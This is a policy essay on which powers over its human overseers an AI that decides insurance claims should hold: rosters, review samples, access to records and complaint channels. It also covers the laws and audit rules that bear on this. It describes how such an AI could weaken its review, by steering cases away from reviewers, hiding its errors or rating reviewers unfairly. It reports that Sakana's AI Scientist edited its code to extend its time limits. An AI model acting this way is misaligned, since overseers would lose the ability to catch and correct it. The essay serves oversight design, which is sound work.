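The third premise means that the AI's wrong decisions may be less likely than its sound ones to get a proper review. They could instead be more likely to get one, because an AI that can identify its doubtful decisions can send them to reviewers. At the rates assumed earlier, 400 cases selected by risk contain 40 wrongful refusals, while 400 random cases contain about four. This is the best objection to the whole argument, and a good reason to let the AI choose most of the queue. But the AI is probably confident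 about many of the other 60 wrongful refusals that week, so the misjudgement that caused them also keeps them out of the queue.

Developers also train models to respect oversight. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, which it published in January 2026 as *Claude's new constitution*. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. This training should make intentional steering less likely, but it does much less to prevent errors and side effects, because a model can respect its overseers and still wrongly believe that every flat roof is felt. Anthropic prioritizes safety because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. A company that accepts this reasoning shouldn't rely on those values to keep the roster sound, and an AI that respects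 oversight has no reason to object if people keep the roster.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because overseers can look beyond their queue and customers complain. If one in ten of the 100 wrongly refused policyholders complains, the company hears about ten wrongful refusals a week, twice as many as a random sample of 500 would contain. However, nobody complains about being overpaid, so complaints won't reveal the $120,000 payment for repairs that never happened. If the AI also answers the complaints, it can tell each homeowner that the policy excludes felt roofs, and the reviewers may never hear about the complaints. A reviewer searching beyond her queue needs spare time, access to records and a reason to look, all of which the AI can influence.

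So the fourth premise is true at some companies and false at others, and a company can deliberately make it false. It can take the roster away from the AI, or let the AI keep the roster and build a channel that would expose a bad one. Spending an hour on a random sample may do more good than spending it making a roster by hand. But the channel is independent only if the AI can't control it, so the company has to keep at least control of the channel.

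### Human managers and fair rosters

Human managers have the same conflict of interest. A head of claims who earns a bonus for fast turnaround has reasons to overload reviewers and sideline the strictest one, and companies often let such managers draw up rosters. The insurer should therefore give the reserved powers to someone other than the head of claims.

When the same AI decides the 10,000 claims and selects cases for review, a single mistake can both cause wrongful refusals and hide them. This is less likely if the head of claims selects the cases, because he didn't decide the claims, and if he misunderstands flat roofs, his mistake is unlikely to match the AI's.

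AI rosters may also be fairer, since a manager may give the best shifts to friends, while software can apply one rule to everyone. This matters because reviewers who feel cheated may care less about the work. But a fair roster can still be bad for oversight. The AI could give all six reviewers the same hours and still keep every storm claim away from the specialist. The company can keep most of the benefit by letting the AI draft the roster within limits people set, or by drawing lots for the unpopular shifts.

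### Sorting the powers

A workable rule is to give the AI a power only if a check outside its control would reveal misuse in time. For example, if the AI picks 400 cases for review and picks them poorly, another 100 picked at random will eventually reveal the problem, but probably nothing will if the AI picks those too.

| Power | Verdict | What the AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing overseers | Withhold | Report facts about a reviewer's conduct to a manager |
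| Rating overseers | Withhold | Supply raw counts |
| Revoking access to logs and records | Withhold, apart from a short emergency lock | Suggest removals |
| Choosing the review sample | Allow within limits | Choose up to 400 of the 500 cases |
| Setting minimum staffing and time per case | Withhold | Plan shifts that respect the minimums |
| Controlling the route for complaints | Withhold | Translate complaints and acknowledge receipt |
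| Changing these rules | Withhold | Suggest changes |
| Pointing out its own doubtful decisions | Allow freely | – |

Someone also has to hold the powers that the AI doesn't. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. These users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

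Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest a result. They say these people also need time, training and staff. Fieldwork in one laboratory can't show which arrangement works best, but the advice is sensible. If no specific person holds a reserved power, the AI will probably end up exercising it because the AI is always available.

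**Appointing and dismissing.** In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by 80% under a package of rules that stopped plants choosing and paying their auditors. Keeping these decisions with people takes the insurer little work, because a team of six might replace one or two members a year. A wrong dismissal is also hard to reverse, because the storm specialist may have another job by the time a test shows that the catch rate has fallen.

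**Rating.** A score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the work. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, struggled with software that scored her empathy, because of her hoarse voice. At the insurer, the AI would also be scoring people on how they treat its own decisions. It may supply counts of completed cases, but it can make any reviewer look slow by assigning her the long ones, so the person doing the rating should know which cases each reviewer had. Back-checks and seeded faults are a better basis for a rating than speed, if there are enough of them.

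**Revoking access.** An overseer may need the logs even when she can see the result. Passi and Singh describe a task in which an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, the answer fell within the permitted range. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the error only by examining how the agent had worked.

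The one good reason to let an AI lock an account is that waiting for a manager could be harmful, for example if someone logs in as a reviewer at 2 a.m. and starts downloading customers' bank details. The insurer could let the AI lock the account until 9 a.m., with an automatic alert to a person who decides what happens next. A second lock on the same account within a month should need that person's approval first, because otherwise the AI could renew the lock every night.

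**Choosing the sample.** The AI may choose most of the cases in the sample, but people need to keep control of the random part and the list they draw it from. They should also decide its size, since an AI that could shrink the random part from 100 cases to five would control nearly the whole sample.

**Minimum staffing and time.** Reading what an AI did can take longer than reading its answer. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that received a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer with eight minutes per case could check the answer but would not have time to check how the agents reached it.

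The insurer's six reviewers have 12,600 minutes a week between them. With a minimum of 20 minutes per case, the AI could send them at most 630 cases. A single minimum would still let it give storm claims the same 20 minutes as cracked windscreens, so the company should set one for each type of claim. If storm claims get at least 45 minutes, a week with 100 of them has room for

(12,600 − 100 × 45) ÷ 20 = 405

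other cases. The AI can do what it likes above those minimums. They cost something, because after a big storm the queue will grow until the company hires help or decides to review fewer cases, but at least a person makes that decision openly.

Complaints from customers and reviewers should reach a person in their original wording. An AI summary could turn "my roof is metal" into "customer disputes exclusion". Reviewers also need somewhere to compare unusual cases without the AI reading what they write. Similarly, the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give the people who work through them a private and secure way to contact each other and their representatives, and it bars platforms from monitoring those messages.

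**Changing the rules.** All the other limits depend on the AI being unable to change them. Passi and Singh recall that Sakana AI set time limits on the experiments of its research agent, the AI Scientist. When experiments ran over the limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster. The agent need not have wanted to escape control, because extending the limit was an easy way to finish. An AI with a turnaround target and write access to the 45-minute minimum could likewise lower the minimum to meet its target.

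### The insurer's new arrangement

Suppose the insurer gives the reserved powers to a quality manager who reports to the board, earns no bonus for speed and has a deputy who covers her holidays. She sets the minimums, draws the random cases, rates the reviewers, decides on access and receives the complaints. The AI drafts the roster and chooses 400 cases a week.

In the original failure, the AI left most storm claims out of the queue. The 100 random cases now include them in proportion to their number. If the AI wrongly refuses 100 of them a week and reviewers catch 80% of those they see, the chance that the random cases lead to at least one catch within four weeks is

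1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The calculation assumes that the reviewers can open the photographs and have time to use them, so the company can't keep control of only the sample and leave everything else to the AI. The quality manager should also guarantee the specialist a minimum chance of getting each storm claim.

If the new duties take the quality manager seven hours a week, that is equal to about 3% of the six reviewers' 210 hours. The larger danger is that she stops thinking about her decisions. If she accepts 50 recommended removals of access every Friday without reading them, the AI is in effect deciding who loses access. To guard against this, she could write down her own rating of each reviewer before looking at the AI's counts, and ask each affected reviewer about a removal before approving it.

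A shop like Andon Market doesn't need to reserve all these powers for people, because its staff don't check Luna's work. A small company whose AI makes only low-stakes, reversible decisions could reserve fewer, perhaps just control of the random sample and the complaints inbox, and the power to change the rules.

### Laws that protect overseers

None of the main laws and standards on oversight staff plainly bars an AI from managing its own overseers, although several restrict parts of that work. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive probably comes closest to a ban. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive in national law.

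The article requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems and to assess how individual decisions affect workers. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do this and to override automated decisions. The article also protects them from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job.

If an AI cut an overseer's shifts because she had overridden it, the platform would probably be breaking this rule. If the AI instead moved her to quieter cases at the same pay, she might find it hard to show that anyone had treated her badly. The directive does not specify who or what may draw up her roster or choose her cases.

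The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account. This covers the courier, but the directive doesn't expressly require a human to make the decision to remove the office employee who checks the courier software, unless she also works through the platform. National employment law may require it. An insurance company is almost certainly not a digital labour platform, so the directive wouldn't protect the insurer's reviewers.

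### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California passed a law on automated dismissal on its second attempt. Senator Jerry McNerney's first bill, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he considered its rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Newsom signed a second version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

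California's new law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision and the worker must receive a written notice. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute in full. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

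The human may use the same data that produced the system's output. At the insurer, a manager could confirm from the AI's log that the storm specialist completed the fewest cases per hour without checking who had assigned her the longest ones. The law lets a worker request a description of her own data, which might help her show that her cases were longer. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but it doesn't expressly give workers a right to sue.

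The law doesn't restrict scheduling or the assignment of tasks. Its definition of an automated decision system also excludes "identity and access management tools", presumably to exempt ordinary security software. Software that blocks a reviewer from the photograph archive may therefore fall outside the law. The law protects people from retaliation for using their rights under it, but overturning an AI's decision about a customer isn't one of those rights.

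Another bill, AB 2575, would have protected overseers more directly, but only in healthcare. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the bill would have let workers who care for patients override software that supports clinical decisions, and barred hospitals from punishing them for doing so, even if a patient came to harm. Its author, Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly that healthcare workers take the blame if they follow a wrong output, and that if they "override the machine", they "risk retaliation".

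Newsom vetoed AB 2575 the same day he signed SB 947. He also signed AB 1979, which requires licensed professionals to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). A California nurse therefore has a stronger claim to make the decision, but lacks the specific protection AB 2575 would have given her for disagreeing with the software.

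The hospitals opposed the bill, and there is a reasonable case against protecting every override, because a careless one can hurt someone. The insurer could instead protect reviewers who overturn decisions in good faith and let the quality manager act when back-checks confirm poor accuracy, with the AI having no say in either.

### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates oversight mainly through product design. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

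*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a gap between the two articles. Providers must design oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to implement complex ones. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise, which the paper calls "passive observation". Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for oversight. An employer could argue that this freedom includes using software to schedule the overseers.

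The Act does treat some management software as high-risk. Annex III, its list of sensitive uses, includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers. The insurer's AI would count as high-risk if it assigned cases according to the reviewers' speed. Using it to decide storm claims probably wouldn't count, since the insurance entry on the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

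The Act would require human oversight of the AI's rosters, perhaps more clearly than it would require oversight of the AI's refusals. But it doesn't prevent the insurer from assigning that oversight to one of the six reviewers on the roster. The European Union has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027.

A lawyer could still argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system that controls their access to its records. This reading of Article 14 is plausible, but it's inferred from a general word. More practically, providers could state in their instructions that the system must not manage its own overseers. Deployers have to follow those instructions, although Gardhouse and colleagues question how far this duty extends to oversight arrangements.

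The EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models also doesn't settle which powers over overseers should stay with people. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk but offers little concrete guidance on what to do about it.

### What auditors already have

Accounting has the most developed rules about who controls overseers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States adopted in 2002 after scandals at Enron and other companies, took control of outside auditors away from the managers whose accounts they check. At a listed company, the audit committee now appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, and the auditor reports to the committee. The committee consists of board members who may not take consulting fees from the company. It must also set up a procedure for handling complaints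 about accounting, including anonymous concerns from employees.

These rules reserve several of the powers in the table. Congress wrote them for human managers, and under them even an honest finance director doesn't choose the auditor, so they are a good answer to the objection that reserving such powers unfairly singles out AI.

A listed company would breach the Act if an AI picked its outside auditor without the committee's decision. But the Act covers financial audits, not the people who review an insurer's claims. It also doesn't stop an AI from helping to plan an audit, even if the same AI produced some of the accounts.

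The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) apply similar ideas to a company's own auditors. The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, and the auditors need unrestricted access to the relevant records and people. Those rules would protect an internal auditor who tested the insurer's AI, but not the claims reviewers, who work for the department they check.

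A company can adopt the auditors' rules without waiting for a new law. To start closing the gap, lawmakers could say that no AI system may set the hours, cases, access, pay or employment of the people who oversee it, except within limits set by a person outside its control. The hard part would be deciding what counts as the same system. A rule based only on product names would still let separate rostering software set the hours of the claims AI's overseers, even if both ran on the same model.
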